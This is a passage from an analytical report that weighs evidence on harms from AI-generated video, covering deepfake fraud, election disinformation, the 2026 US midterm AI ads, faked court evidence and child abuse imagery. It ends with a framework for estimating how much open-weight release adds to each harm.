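| LTX-Video (open-weight), animating a still image | 79% |
| Wan VACE (open-weight), extending real footage beyond its frame | 49% |
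| Veo 3 (closed), working from text | 43% |

The results don't show that LTX-Video is less convincing than Veo 3, because the researchers used a different model for each technique, with only six clips apiece. The difference could come from the model, the technique or the choice of clips. The researchers also report a general bias towards calling footage AI-generated, but their averages suggest a slight bias the other way, since participants took 43% of the AI clips for real and 36% of the real clips for AI.

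*FakeParts* (2025) found a higher accuracy of 75.3% when 80 people each judged 20 clips. The fakes included partly altered videos, and some had obvious changes of style. Participants did better than every automatic detector in the study.

None of these experiments closely resembles a fraud. Participants knew that some clips were fake, and their only task was to spot them. An employee on a fraudulent call is listening to instructions, perhaps over a poor connection, and has no reason to expect a fake. But the employee may know the real person well enough to notice a wrong phrase or gesture. Sarfraz and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which good deepfakes misled untrained viewers in 75.5% of cases. If older techniques already fooled viewers most of the time, better generators may not add many victims.

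### Grades for the four kinds of fraud

In this table, "any medium" includes cloned voices.

| Kind of fraud | Occurrence, any medium | Occurrence, generated video | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake executives | Recorded in isolated cases | Shown possible | Tool unknown |
| Endorsements in investment advertisements | Recorded at scale | Shown possible | Tool unknown |
| Romance scams with live face changes | Recorded in isolated cases | Shown possible | Other tool identified |
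| Attacks on identity checks | Recorded in isolated cases | Forecast only | Tool unknown |

The grade for advertisements is the most debatable. Unit 42 counted domains, not victims, and the FBI counted losses without separating false endorsements from other uses of AI. Together, their findings make hundreds of victims very likely. For fake executives, a full list of victims from the New York case might justify the same grade. The evidence suggests that romance scammers used face-swap programs, though it doesn't identify the program in every case. Identity checks get the lowest grade for generated video because neither the Hong Kong cases nor the 2026 experiment shows whether a video generator could pass one.

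## Political disinformation

A political deepfake usually has to sway thousands of votes to change an election, whereas a deepfake fraud can succeed by fooling one employee. Warnings about political deepfakes tend to combine three claims: that the videos circulate, that people believe them, and that this changes who wins. There is now strong evidence that they circulate. The evidence that people believe them comes mostly from experiments, and there is almost no evidence that they have changed election results.

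### The forecast for 2024

In January 2024, at the start of a year in which more than two billion people would vote, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said that AI was making the problem worse. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recounts that people in the United States expected a "first AI election" in 2024, and that experts thought deepfakes and fabricated evidence of vote-rigging might overwhelm the public. The article repeats the warning for the November 2026 midterms.

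These forecasts were vague about numbers. The Forum did not say how many voters would be misled or which results might change. But much of the coverage reflected a fear that fakes would mislead enough people to swing a close race, and researchers have since tested that claim.

### What the audits counted

The best-known audit is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It examined all 78 cases of AI use that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024, and found that in 39 of them the people responsible had not meant to deceive anyone. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation, and a candidate in California who had laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

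For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI, by hiring a video editor, a Photoshop expert or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Four of the 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception. One supposed deepfake turned out to be a video with a hired actor.

Simpler fakes, known as "cheap fakes", were also far more common than AI content. They include falsely captioned old footage and ordinary edits, such as a clip of the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi with the word "not" cut out. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, which found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one.

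The cost estimates show that making one fake seldom requires AI, but they are less informative about producing fakes in volume. At $300 each, a thousand versions for a thousand audiences would cost $300,000 by hand, and a video generator could make them for a small fraction of that. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the bottleneck has always been getting fakes in front of people, not making them. They also argue that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and are looking for more, so extra fakes compete for the same partisan audience. They think this argument applies best in polarised countries where both sides already campaign heavily. It may therefore apply less well to a local election with little news coverage.

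In written evidence to the British Parliament, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, also concluded that AI had not meaningfully affected election results in 2024. It said there was little misleading AI content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with them. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that the institute's researchers had counted 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections. TechInformed reported that an earlier study had found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023.

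The institute's researchers found no measurable effect on the US result either, according to DIGIT. PolitiFact reported that two of the main false stories late in that campaign, about migrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread with little use of AI. The best-known AI fake of the year used only audio. It was a phone call in President Biden's voice telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, and a magician made it in 20 minutes for $1.

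All these audits can miss cases. A team writing for Brookings, an American think tank, found 71 examples of AI use partly by scrolling through Meta's and Google's advertising archives for a small grey label. The label was missing from the data they could export, so they couldn't search for it. Counts of viral cases also leave out fakes that spread in private chats. The audits are good evidence that there was no large wave of deepfakes in the 2024 elections, but they can't rule out smaller effects.

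### Wars and state-run campaigns after 2024

The 2024 audits predate realistic video generators that anyone could use. In March 2022, an early wartime deepfake showed Ukraine's President Zelensky telling his people to surrender, but it was too crude to fool many of them. By June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, people were passing off generated clips of missile strikes and wrecked aircraft as real footage. BBC Verify found that the three most viewed fakes together had over 100 million views. GetReal, a company that sells deepfake detection, linked some of the war clips to Veo 3, a closed model from Google.

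Later that year, fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering spread online, some with a visible watermark from OpenAI's Sora, another closed service. A watermark identifies the tool only if nobody crops or blurs it, and clips made on a home computer seldom have one. The Veo and Sora cases therefore show that propagandists use closed services, but not what share of wartime fakes comes from open-weight models.

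The case that comes closest to linking political disinformation to an open-weight model involves still images. In July 2025 WIRED reported on Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that imitates news organisations. Researchers from Reset Tech and Check First, two groups that study online manipulation, ran some of the campaign's images through a detector, which gave a high probability that they came from Flux. Some versions of Flux can be downloaded and others run only on hosted services, so even a correct match does not prove that the campaign used open weights. The campaign's videos relied heavily on real footage with cloned voices.

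State-run campaigns also make heavy use of AI text. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories with news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them. This is a clearer case of deception than most viral videos, because editors accepted the stories as genuine. Russian intelligence services also tried to influence US voters with AI in 2024, but the Ash Center, a Harvard research centre, found it unclear whether they had much success.

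Fakes can also spread after attacks and other emergencies, because people want news before journalists have checked it. A fake that would fail over a month-long campaign might still cause harm in the first few hours of a crisis. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Turing Institute's security researchers urged the British government to prepare a response to AI disinformation after events such as terror attacks.

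### Two fake withdrawals in 2025

Two fake videos in 2025 falsely reported that a candidate had withdrawn from an election. On the eve of the Buenos Aires city election in May, a video appeared to show former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing his party's leading candidate. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October, a fake news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly pulling out of the race.

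A false withdrawal is more dangerous than most political fakes because it can persuade a candidate's supporters that voting for her is pointless, without changing their opinion of her. Connolly won by a wide margin. Macri's party did badly, but that alone is no evidence that the video was to blame. As with scam advertisements, lip-syncing could have produced both fakes without a video generator.

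### The US midterms of November 2026

AI video became an ordinary campaign tool in the midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count of ads that someone had made or enhanced with AI:

| As of | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
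| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Late October | 289 | over $187 million |

Wright (2026) reports in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere* that spending on AI ads in the 2024 election season was under $50,000. Republican candidates and allied groups ran 82% of the 289 ads and accounted for about 90% of the spending on airtime.

Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers found the ads through news reports, on-screen disclaimers and their own viewing. They call the total an undercount because AI use is often impossible to see and no federal rule requires a label. As of September, 69% of the ads they had found carried no AI disclaimer.

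These figures measure how widely the ads circulated, not whether they deceived anyone. The count includes ads that used AI only to improve a picture, and the project's totals do not separate out deepfakes of real people. Most of the $187 million was spent on showing the ads, and without AI, campaigns would probably have spent much of it on conventional attack ads.

The individual ads vary a good deal in how misleading they are. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, describes these examples:

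- In Georgia, a Republican group showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments. The ads did not disclose that the scenes were AI-generated.
- In Michigan, a group invented a board game in which the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed played with cards reading "Death to America". A written and spoken notice said that the ad used AI.
- In Pennsylvania, a fake Governor Josh Shapiro told viewers that the ad itself was made with AI.
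- In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with crayon.

According to PolitiFact, an earlier ad used fake footage of Talarico reading aloud posts he had actually written. Such an ad is hard to classify as either deceptive or honest, because the words are accurate but an invented tone of voice or expression can change how a viewer understands them.

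Some ads made no attempt to look real. A video supporting Spencer Pratt for mayor of Los Angeles showed him as a Batman-like hero and drew more than five million views, but few viewers could have mistaken it for real footage. Pratt lost in the primary. In North Carolina, Jessica Bichler beat the state senator whose AI ad had shown her tied in knots, and Talarico won his Senate race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year.

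*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) and *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (CNA, 2026) both conclude that AI ads had little effect on voters. They are probably right that there was no large effect, but the election results alone are weak evidence. Republicans ran most of the ads in a year when they lost across the country for many other reasons. Without the deepfakes, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if they had created sympathy for him. A proper test would compare similar voters who did and did not see a given ad.

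Neither Solender nor Wright names the generator behind any of the ads. A campaign with a media budget can hire a production company or pay for a closed service, so it needs open weights less than someone whose requests every large company refuses. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found in tests that closed chatbots still produce some deceptive election images.

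### Whether a fake video persuades people more than text

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, describes two experiments conducted with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. In one, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained the same invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip or a text story.

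A deepfake video of Elizabeth Warren deceived 42% of the people who saw it, compared with 44% for fake audio and 42% for fake text, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. These differences were not statistically significant. The video made people like Warren less, but its effect was no larger than that of an ordinary attack ad. It was slightly larger than the effect of the fake audio and text, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

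The same people later tried to pick out fakes from a set of news clips. Sensational fakes were easier to spot. While 89% recognised a fake of Donald Trump resigning, only 21% recognised one of Hillary Clinton making a dull point about tax. A deepfake that could ruin a candidate is therefore less likely to convince people than one that changes very little.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that video is especially persuasive to voters. But it dates from 2020, when making a convincing deepfake required professional help, and it tested only one scandal about one famous politician. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) also says that deepfakes may be no more persuasive than text, but warns that there is little research on how persuasive or common they are.

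Deepfakes influence some people even after a warning. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake of either a fictional official admitting to a bribe or a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The table gives the share who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| What participants saw | Bribery video | Meat-eating video |
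|---|---|---|
| Deepfake with no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake with a general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | not tested |
| Deepfake with a warning that this video was one | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real video with the confession obscured | 10.4% | not tested |

A specific warning helped a lot, but about half of the participants who got one still relied on the fake. In the meat-eating experiment, 50% of the participants who said they believed the specific warning still relied on the fake.

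These numbers probably overstate the effect on voters. Participants knew the fictional official only from the video, and some may have answered as if they were judging a character in a story. A voter who has followed a senator for years can weigh a clip against what they already know. The groups were also small, with 34 to 56 people for each deepfake figure in the table.

None of these experiments shows how long the effect of a political deepfake lasts. The nearest comparison is a study of chatbots, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 36% to 42% of the change in British adults' opinions after a conversation remained a month later. But those participants had discussed a policy with the chatbot, and the effect of a short attack video may fade faster.

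Small effects could still matter in a close race. If a fake moved one voter in 200 from one candidate to the other, it would close a one-point gap. An experiment that divided 5,000 people into two equal groups would usually miss a shift that small, because chance alone can produce a difference of nearly three points between groups of that size. The experiments can't rule out an effect big enough to decide a very close election, although the fake would have to reach most of the electorate to have that effect.

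### The liar's dividend

Realistic fakes also make it easier to deny real footage, an effect the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend." Once people know that videos can be faked, a politician caught on camera can claim that the footage is fake.

Donald Trump has provided two examples of a politician dismissing evidence as AI-generated. In August 2024 he falsely said that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd in Detroit. In September 2025 he suggested that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was AI-generated, although his press office had already treated it as genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just blame AI. His claim about the Detroit crowd was easy to disprove because many people had photographed it. Such denials are likely to work better when there is only one recording.

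To measure how much politicians benefit from falsely calling a scandal fake, researchers have shown people a real scandal and varied the politician's response. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports from several such studies that politicians of either party can gain support this way. But the denial was less believable when the evidence was a video than when it was only a written report. The paper dates from May 2024, before the current video generators. If people have since become less willing to trust video, the gap may have narrowed, and repeating the experiments would show whether it has.

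Viewers also dismiss real footage without prompting. In the 2020 experiments, half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats believed a genuine clip in which Barack Obama hinted at a deal with Russia's president. Among Republicans, 81% believed a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19, compared with 58% of Democrats. Barari and colleagues attribute such differences to partisanship. People may now use deepfakes to justify disbelief they would have felt anyway.

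Wrong labels can discredit real video too. When Clark and Lewandowsky told participants that the genuine bribery video was a deepfake, the share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. General warnings can also make people doubt real videos. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told people that at least one of five videos was fake. Only one was fake, but nearly half of the people flagged more than one. Some of the harm to trust may therefore come from warnings about deepfakes rather than the deepfakes themselves.

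### The argument that the damage is slow

Several researchers think that looking for changed election results misses the main harm. Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI video will in the long run make voters care less whether information is accurate. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that one of the main worries among US election officials surveyed was that AI content would undermine trust in the voting process. An audit that counts viral fakes one election at a time could not detect such a gradual change.

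Some evidence supports the mechanism. Hameleers and colleagues cite earlier research in which a political deepfake confused viewers without convincing them, and the confused viewers trusted news on social media less. Fakes mostly reach partisans, which the Turing Institute says helps explain why election results did not change. But the same fakes can deepen hostility between people who had already chosen their candidates. The researcher Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at this in 2024.

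Sceptics can answer that trust in the media was falling long before AI video generators existed. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the decline on polarisation and the collapse of journalism's income, and existing studies can't separate the effects of those causes from the effects of AI. The argument that deepfakes slowly erode trust is also hard to disprove if every election without visible harm is counted as one where the harm was hidden. Researchers could test this better by following the same people for several years and checking whether those who saw more political deepfakes lost more trust than similar people who saw fewer. A lasting loss of trust is a reasonable concern, but so far the evidence for it comes from short experiments.

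### Grades for circulation, deception and changed results

| Claim | Occurrence, any medium | Occurrence, generated video | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political fakes and AI ads circulate | Recorded at scale | Recorded at scale | Tool unknown |
| They deceive people | Recorded in isolated cases | Shown possible | Tool unknown |
| They change election results | Forecast only | Forecast only | Tool unknown |
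| Politicians dismiss real footage as fake | Recorded in isolated cases | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The circulation grade for video is based on the 289 midterm ads, and it would be lower if most of them turned out to contain only minor AI edits. "Tool unknown" describes the typical case, though investigators have linked some war clips to Veo and Sora. The grade for deception by generated video is cautious because view counts don't measure what people believed. The fakes from the Israel–Iran war drew over 100 million views and very likely fooled many people, and a survey of people who saw them could justify a higher grade.

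## Other forecasts compared with the record

People expected synthetic video to damage much more than elections. In February 2018, a few months after face-swapped pornography began to spread on Reddit, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) said that convincing forgeries might undermine video as evidence and that synthetic media could become a large part of what people see and hear. That July, Chesney and Citron posted the first version of *Deep Fakes* (2019), a law review article whose many scenarios include riots, fake footage of soldiers committing atrocities, public panic and sabotaged business deals.

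Most of these forecasts have no deadline and could still come true, so they can't strictly be called wrong. After eight years, the fairest test is to find the closest real case to each one and check what kind of fake was involved and what effect it had. Two later forecasts are easier to check because they gave dates: a 2022 estimate of how much online content would be synthetic by 2026, and a 2023 prediction by the IWF about abuse video.

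### Abuse video and other crimes against individuals

In October 2023, IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) looked one and five years ahead and predicted that realistic full-motion video would "become commonplace" at some point in that period. By July 2024, when IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* (2024) was published, analysts had found nine face-swapped videos on a forum that had none the previous October. They had also found one fully generated 18-second clip, which flickered and glitched. The IWF said that more lifelike video would come soon.

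This happened within a year. Every AI video that analysts confirmed in the first half of 2025 was realistic enough for UK law to treat it like genuine footage, according to IWF's *Full feature-length AI films of child sexual abuse will be ‘inevitable’* (2025). Both forecasts were essentially right, although "commonplace" was slightly overstated, since AI videos were still only about 5% of the abuse videos the IWF found that year.

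The 2025 forecast that criminals would eventually make feature-length synthetic films of real children has only partly come true. By early 2026, analysts had seen films with several scenes and generated voices. IWF quotes a forum member who said he had spent two weeks making a 30-minute film. That running time is self-reported and falls short of the Oscars' 40-minute threshold for a feature. Most open-weight generators make only a few seconds of video at a time, so he probably joined many short clips together. A longer film would take more time but would not require new technology.

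Chesney and Citron were also largely right about crimes against individuals. They correctly expected that most victims of sexual deepfakes would be women and that blackmailers would use fakes. They also thought that criminals would support false kidnapping claims with fake video or audio. In December 2025 the FBI warned of a similar scheme in which criminals altered photos from social media and sent them to families as proof that they were holding someone.

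### Faked evidence in court

Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that a video of a crime could be compelling "even when provided by an otherwise untrustworthy source". They expected better forgeries to make such videos less compelling. Chesney and Citron listed judges and juries among those who would lose the public's trust.

The best-documented case so far is *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule in their favour without a trial and submitted videos of a supposed witness. According to EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, she suspected that AI had created or altered nine of the exhibits. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the woman in two of the videos spoke in a monotone without natural pauses, and that her mouth did not match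 her words. The footage also looped. The judge could compare the videos with another exhibit, which appeared to be a real recording of the same woman.

The metadata gave Judge Kolakowski another reason for doubt. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), one video had supposedly come from an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features, so those features could not explain the video's odd appearance. In September 2025, Kolakowski threw out the case as a penalty for submitting false testimony.

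The people who submitted the fake lost the case because of it. The fake may not have been generated video in the sense used here, because lip-syncing software could make a nearly motionless face talk from a single photograph. Nobody has publicly identified the tool used to make it.

People have faked recordings for court with much simpler methods. In a British custody dispute that became public in 2020, a mother edited an audio recording so that the father seemed to threaten her. His lawyers exposed the edit by examining the original file.

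The small number of known cases is weak evidence that faked video is rare in court. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes *Mendones* as possibly one of the first documented cases, "or at least one that was caught". A convincing fake that nobody challenges looks like ordinary evidence in the court record, and no court system seems to count suspect exhibits. In May 2025, the committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts decided to hold a rule on deepfakes in reserve, partly because it knew of few cases, but judges can report only the fakes they notice.

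### Markets and military orders

Chesney and Citron listed "threats to the economy" among the possible harms, and imagined a fake video of a chief executive timed to disrupt a merger. The closest case involved a still image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, which spread on Twitter on 22 May 2023. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after local officials said there had been no explosion.

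Plain text has moved the stock market more than generated video has. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted one sentence falsely reporting explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1%, briefly wiping out about $136 billion in value. A fraudster who had bet on such a fall could have profited before prices recovered. Share prices are public and regulators look into sudden drops, so the lack of any known large fall caused by generated video is fairly good evidence that none has happened. It is weaker evidence for the shares of small companies, which few people watch.

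After the fake Zelensky surrender video of 2022, the wartime fake that came closest to a military order was a false address by Vladimir Putin, which hackers broadcast in June 2023 on radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. The fake Putin declared martial law and told people to evacuate. The Kremlin denied it the same day, and there are no reports of a mass evacuation. Both fakes predate realistic video generators. Two weeks before the Zelensky video appeared, the Ukrainian government had warned people to expect a fake surrender.

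The later Sora clips of surrendering soldiers were generated video, but they targeted public opinion and contained no orders. Nobody has shown that they changed how anyone fought. Armies have reasons to keep quiet about being deceived, so a fake that misled a small unit might never become public.

False orders don't require AI either. In October 1943, German speakers working for the Royal Air Force posed as German controllers on the radio and gave false instructions to night-fighter pilots.

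### Violence and public alarm

Chesney and Citron thought that a fake video of a police officer shooting an unarmed person could start a riot. Misleading footage contributed to violence in India in 2018, when mobs killed more than 20 people after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. One of the most widely shared clips came from a Pakistani child-safety film, but someone had cut the ending, which explained that the kidnapping was staged.

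The closest cases involving AI used sound:

- In November 2023, a fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to show him dismissing Remembrance weekend shortly before rival marches in the city. Khan later said that it had almost caused serious disorder.
- In January 2024, a school employee near Baltimore faked a recording of his principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received threats, and police guarded his home.

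There is no well-documented case of generated video setting off a riot or a killing. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because police don't record what rioters had watched. Riots also usually have several causes. The riots in Britain in the summer of 2024 followed a false claim about who had murdered three girls, but many of the rioters were already angry about immigration.

A fake can also cause alarm without leading to violence. Chesney and Citron imagined a fake of emergency officials "announcing" a missile strike. A less dramatic false alarm occurred in north-west England in December 2025, when a picture that seemed to show a damaged railway bridge in Lancaster spread after a small earthquake. The railway operator stopped trains for more than an hour while staff inspected the bridge. The inspection worked as intended, but 32 services were delayed. The picture was probably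 made with AI, though it was a still image rather than a video.

### Trust in video and the share of synthetic content

A general loss of trust in video is the hardest of these forecasts to check because no long-running survey seems to measure trust in video specifically. The Reuters Institute, which surveys news audiences in dozens of countries, found that about 40% of people trusted most news in 2023, 2024 and 2025, while AI video improved greatly. Trust can also fall sharply without AI video. Chesney and Citron cite a survey in which trust in institutions among well-informed Americans fell from 68 to 45 points between 2017 and 2018.

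In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers still judged most of the real footage to be real. People are unsure about video but have not stopped believing it. They could still lose trust in it more slowly.

The best-known numerical forecast is in Europol's *Facing Reality* (April 2022), which says that, according to experts, "as much as 90%" of online content may be synthetic by 2026. The wording allows for a much lower share, and "content" could mean files, hours of video or what people see. If it means all online material, a 90% share would require nine times as much synthetic material as everything else, including decades of existing pages and videos.

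Counts of newer material are also well below 90%:

- Graphite, a marketing company, studied 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI wrote about half of those published since late 2024.
- Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and looked at the first 500 short videos it was shown. It judged 104 of them, or 21%, to be AI-generated.

Both companies could have misclassified some items, and the shares may have risen since. But the share in Kapwing's test would have had to more than quadruple in about a year to reach 90%, so Europol's figure was almost certainly too high. The vaguer 2018 forecast that synthetic media might become a large part of what people see has been much more accurate. A high share would not necessarily be harmful, since Europol expected most synthetic media to be made for purposes such as games and better services.

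### Why some forecasts came true and others did not

In this table, "any medium" covers AI-made or altered pictures, sound and video, but not fakes in plain text.

| Forecast | Closest case | Occurrence, any medium | Occurrence, generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic abuse video becomes common | IWF's 2025 videos | Recorded at scale | Recorded at scale |
| Feature-length abuse films | 30-minute film, by its maker's account | Shown possible | Shown possible |
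| Faked evidence decides a court case | *Mendones*, a talking face | Recorded in isolated cases | Shown possible |
| A fake moves markets | Pentagon explosion, a still | Recorded in isolated cases | Shown possible |
| Troops obey a fake order or surrender | Fake Zelensky and Putin addresses | Shown possible | Shown possible |
| A fake sets off violence | Edited kidnapping clip in India | Recorded in isolated cases | Forecast only |
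| A fake causes public alarm | Lancaster bridge, a still | Recorded in isolated cases | Shown possible |
| Trust in video collapses | None | Forecast only | Forecast only |
| 90% of online content is synthetic by 2026 | 21% of one YouTube feed | Forecast only | Forecast only |

The clearest difference between these harms is whether the maker has to deceive anyone. People who seek out AI abuse videos often know that they are synthetic and want them anyway, so exposing the videos as fake does not undo the harm. A video of a false order or a fake explosion loses its effect once people learn it is fake.

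It also matters whether a single deception is enough to cause the harm. A scammer needs one employee to make a payment, whereas a general collapse of trust requires millions of people to change their minds, which is one reason to expect it to be slow. Chesney and Citron worried about fakes timed for "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which someone makes a decision that cannot be reversed. Arup's bank transfers fit that description. Most share trades do not, because prices can recover, although an investor who sold at the bottom would still lose money.

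But a single successful fake would also be enough to do harm in a courtroom or on a battlefield, and few such cases are on record. Part of the reason is that the other side in court has a strong motive to examine a recording, and armies can confirm an order through their own channels. Chesney and Citron discussed Russian hoaxes about a chemical disaster in Louisiana and an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta, which did little harm because they lacked evidence and the facts were easy to check. Video generators can now fabricate the kind of evidence those hoaxes lacked, but the facts of a large public event are still easy to check.

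Many of the forecasts underestimated simpler methods. A hacked account moved the stock market more than an AI picture did, and an old film with its ending removed helped cause killings. Generated video adds little where a sentence or a re-edited clip already works. It adds more to child abuse video, because older tools such as face swaps could not easily produce a realistic new scene of a particular child.

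This explanation was formed after the outcomes were known, and nine forecasts are too few to test it. If it is right, faked video should succeed in private disputes, such as custody and housing cases, before it moves a major stock market or prompts an army to act. These disputes often depend on events that no one else witnessed, and many people in them cannot afford an expert to examine a recording. A court system could test this by having specialists examine a random sample of the recordings submitted in such cases.

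## How much open release adds to each harm

The uplift from an open-weight model is usually smaller than the number of abusive clips people made with it, because some of them would otherwise have used another tool. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this uplift "marginal risk" and set out six steps for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other people adapt. The paper's 25 authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the audit of 78 election deepfakes, and some people who worked for organisations that release or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face.

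### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

The paper works through the steps for NCII, mainly in still images:

1. *Identify the threat.* Individuals and groups alter pictures of public figures and people they know, and many of them organise on Reddit or Telegram.
2. *Describe the risk without open models.* People had long used Photoshop and face swaps for this. One Telegram bot built on older methods had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
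3. *Describe the existing defences.* Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit service coordinates removals between them. The older software was already too widespread to withdraw.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* People could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the result. They could also bypass its guardrails easily. News reports described several real cases.
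5. *Judge how easily people can defend against it.* Image models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread was not feasible. Cracking down on models tailored for NCII was.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if later models have strong safeguards, people can go on misusing the earlier ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for NCII. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They made that second judgement in February 2024, and AI models have since become far better at finding flaws.

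The team also reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only the study on child sexual abuse material covered all six steps. It found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined, and that most of them came from Stable Diffusion models. The disinformation study showed that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write, but did not show that the propaganda works. The NCII study did not compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop, so the conclusion about NCII rests on reasoning and known cases rather than a measured difference.

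### How the US government used the idea

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied the same idea in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). Its *Background* chapter sets three conditions for counting a risk or benefit as marginal:

- It must be greater with open weights than with closed models.
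- It must be greater than with other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- It must come from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already out.

NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* chapter concludes that open models add to the risk of AI CSAM and NCII because they let people make so much of it so quickly. It acknowledges that the best-known NCII case of 2024, the fake images of Taylor Swift, came from a closed model. NTIA thought that open models might not add much to the risk of political deepfakes, since people could already make them with closed models. These findings match those of Kapoor and colleagues, but NTIA took its definition of marginal risk from their paper, so the two are not fully independent.

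NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. In a passage quoted by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, NTIA said models were changing too fast to tell whether the marginal risks of open ones outweighed the benefits. It also saw a problem with waiting for evidence, because the evidence may arrive only after a model has been released and nobody can recall it.

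NTIA was asked to cover models with at least 10 billion parameters. No open-weight image generator was that large at the time, so NTIA had to extrapolate from smaller ones. The large version of Wan 2.2 would meet that threshold, since each of its two networks has about 14 billion parameters. Federal policy has since moved further towards openness. President Trump revoked the executive order that called for NTIA's report in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

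### A formula for uplift

Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor NTIA put a number on the added harm. A simple formula shows what such a number would depend on:

Uplift = harm with open release − harm without it

Harm = N × s × n × h

N is the number of people who try to make an abusive item, s is the share who succeed, n is the average number of items each of them makes, and h is the average harm per item. Open release can change all four. It may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and an app built on an open model raises the share who succeed. Free local use removes the limit on how many items each person can make, and a more convincing clip may do more harm.

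The numbers in this table are invented. In the first pair of rows, every closed service refuses sexual requests, so without open release, people have only older tools. In the second pair, one popular closed service accepts them but charges for each clip.

| Invented case | People who try | Share who succeed | Clips each | Harm per clip | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed services refuse, with open release | 1,000 | 40% | 10 | 1 | 4,000 |
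| Closed services refuse, without it | 1,000 | 5% | 4 | 1 | 200 |
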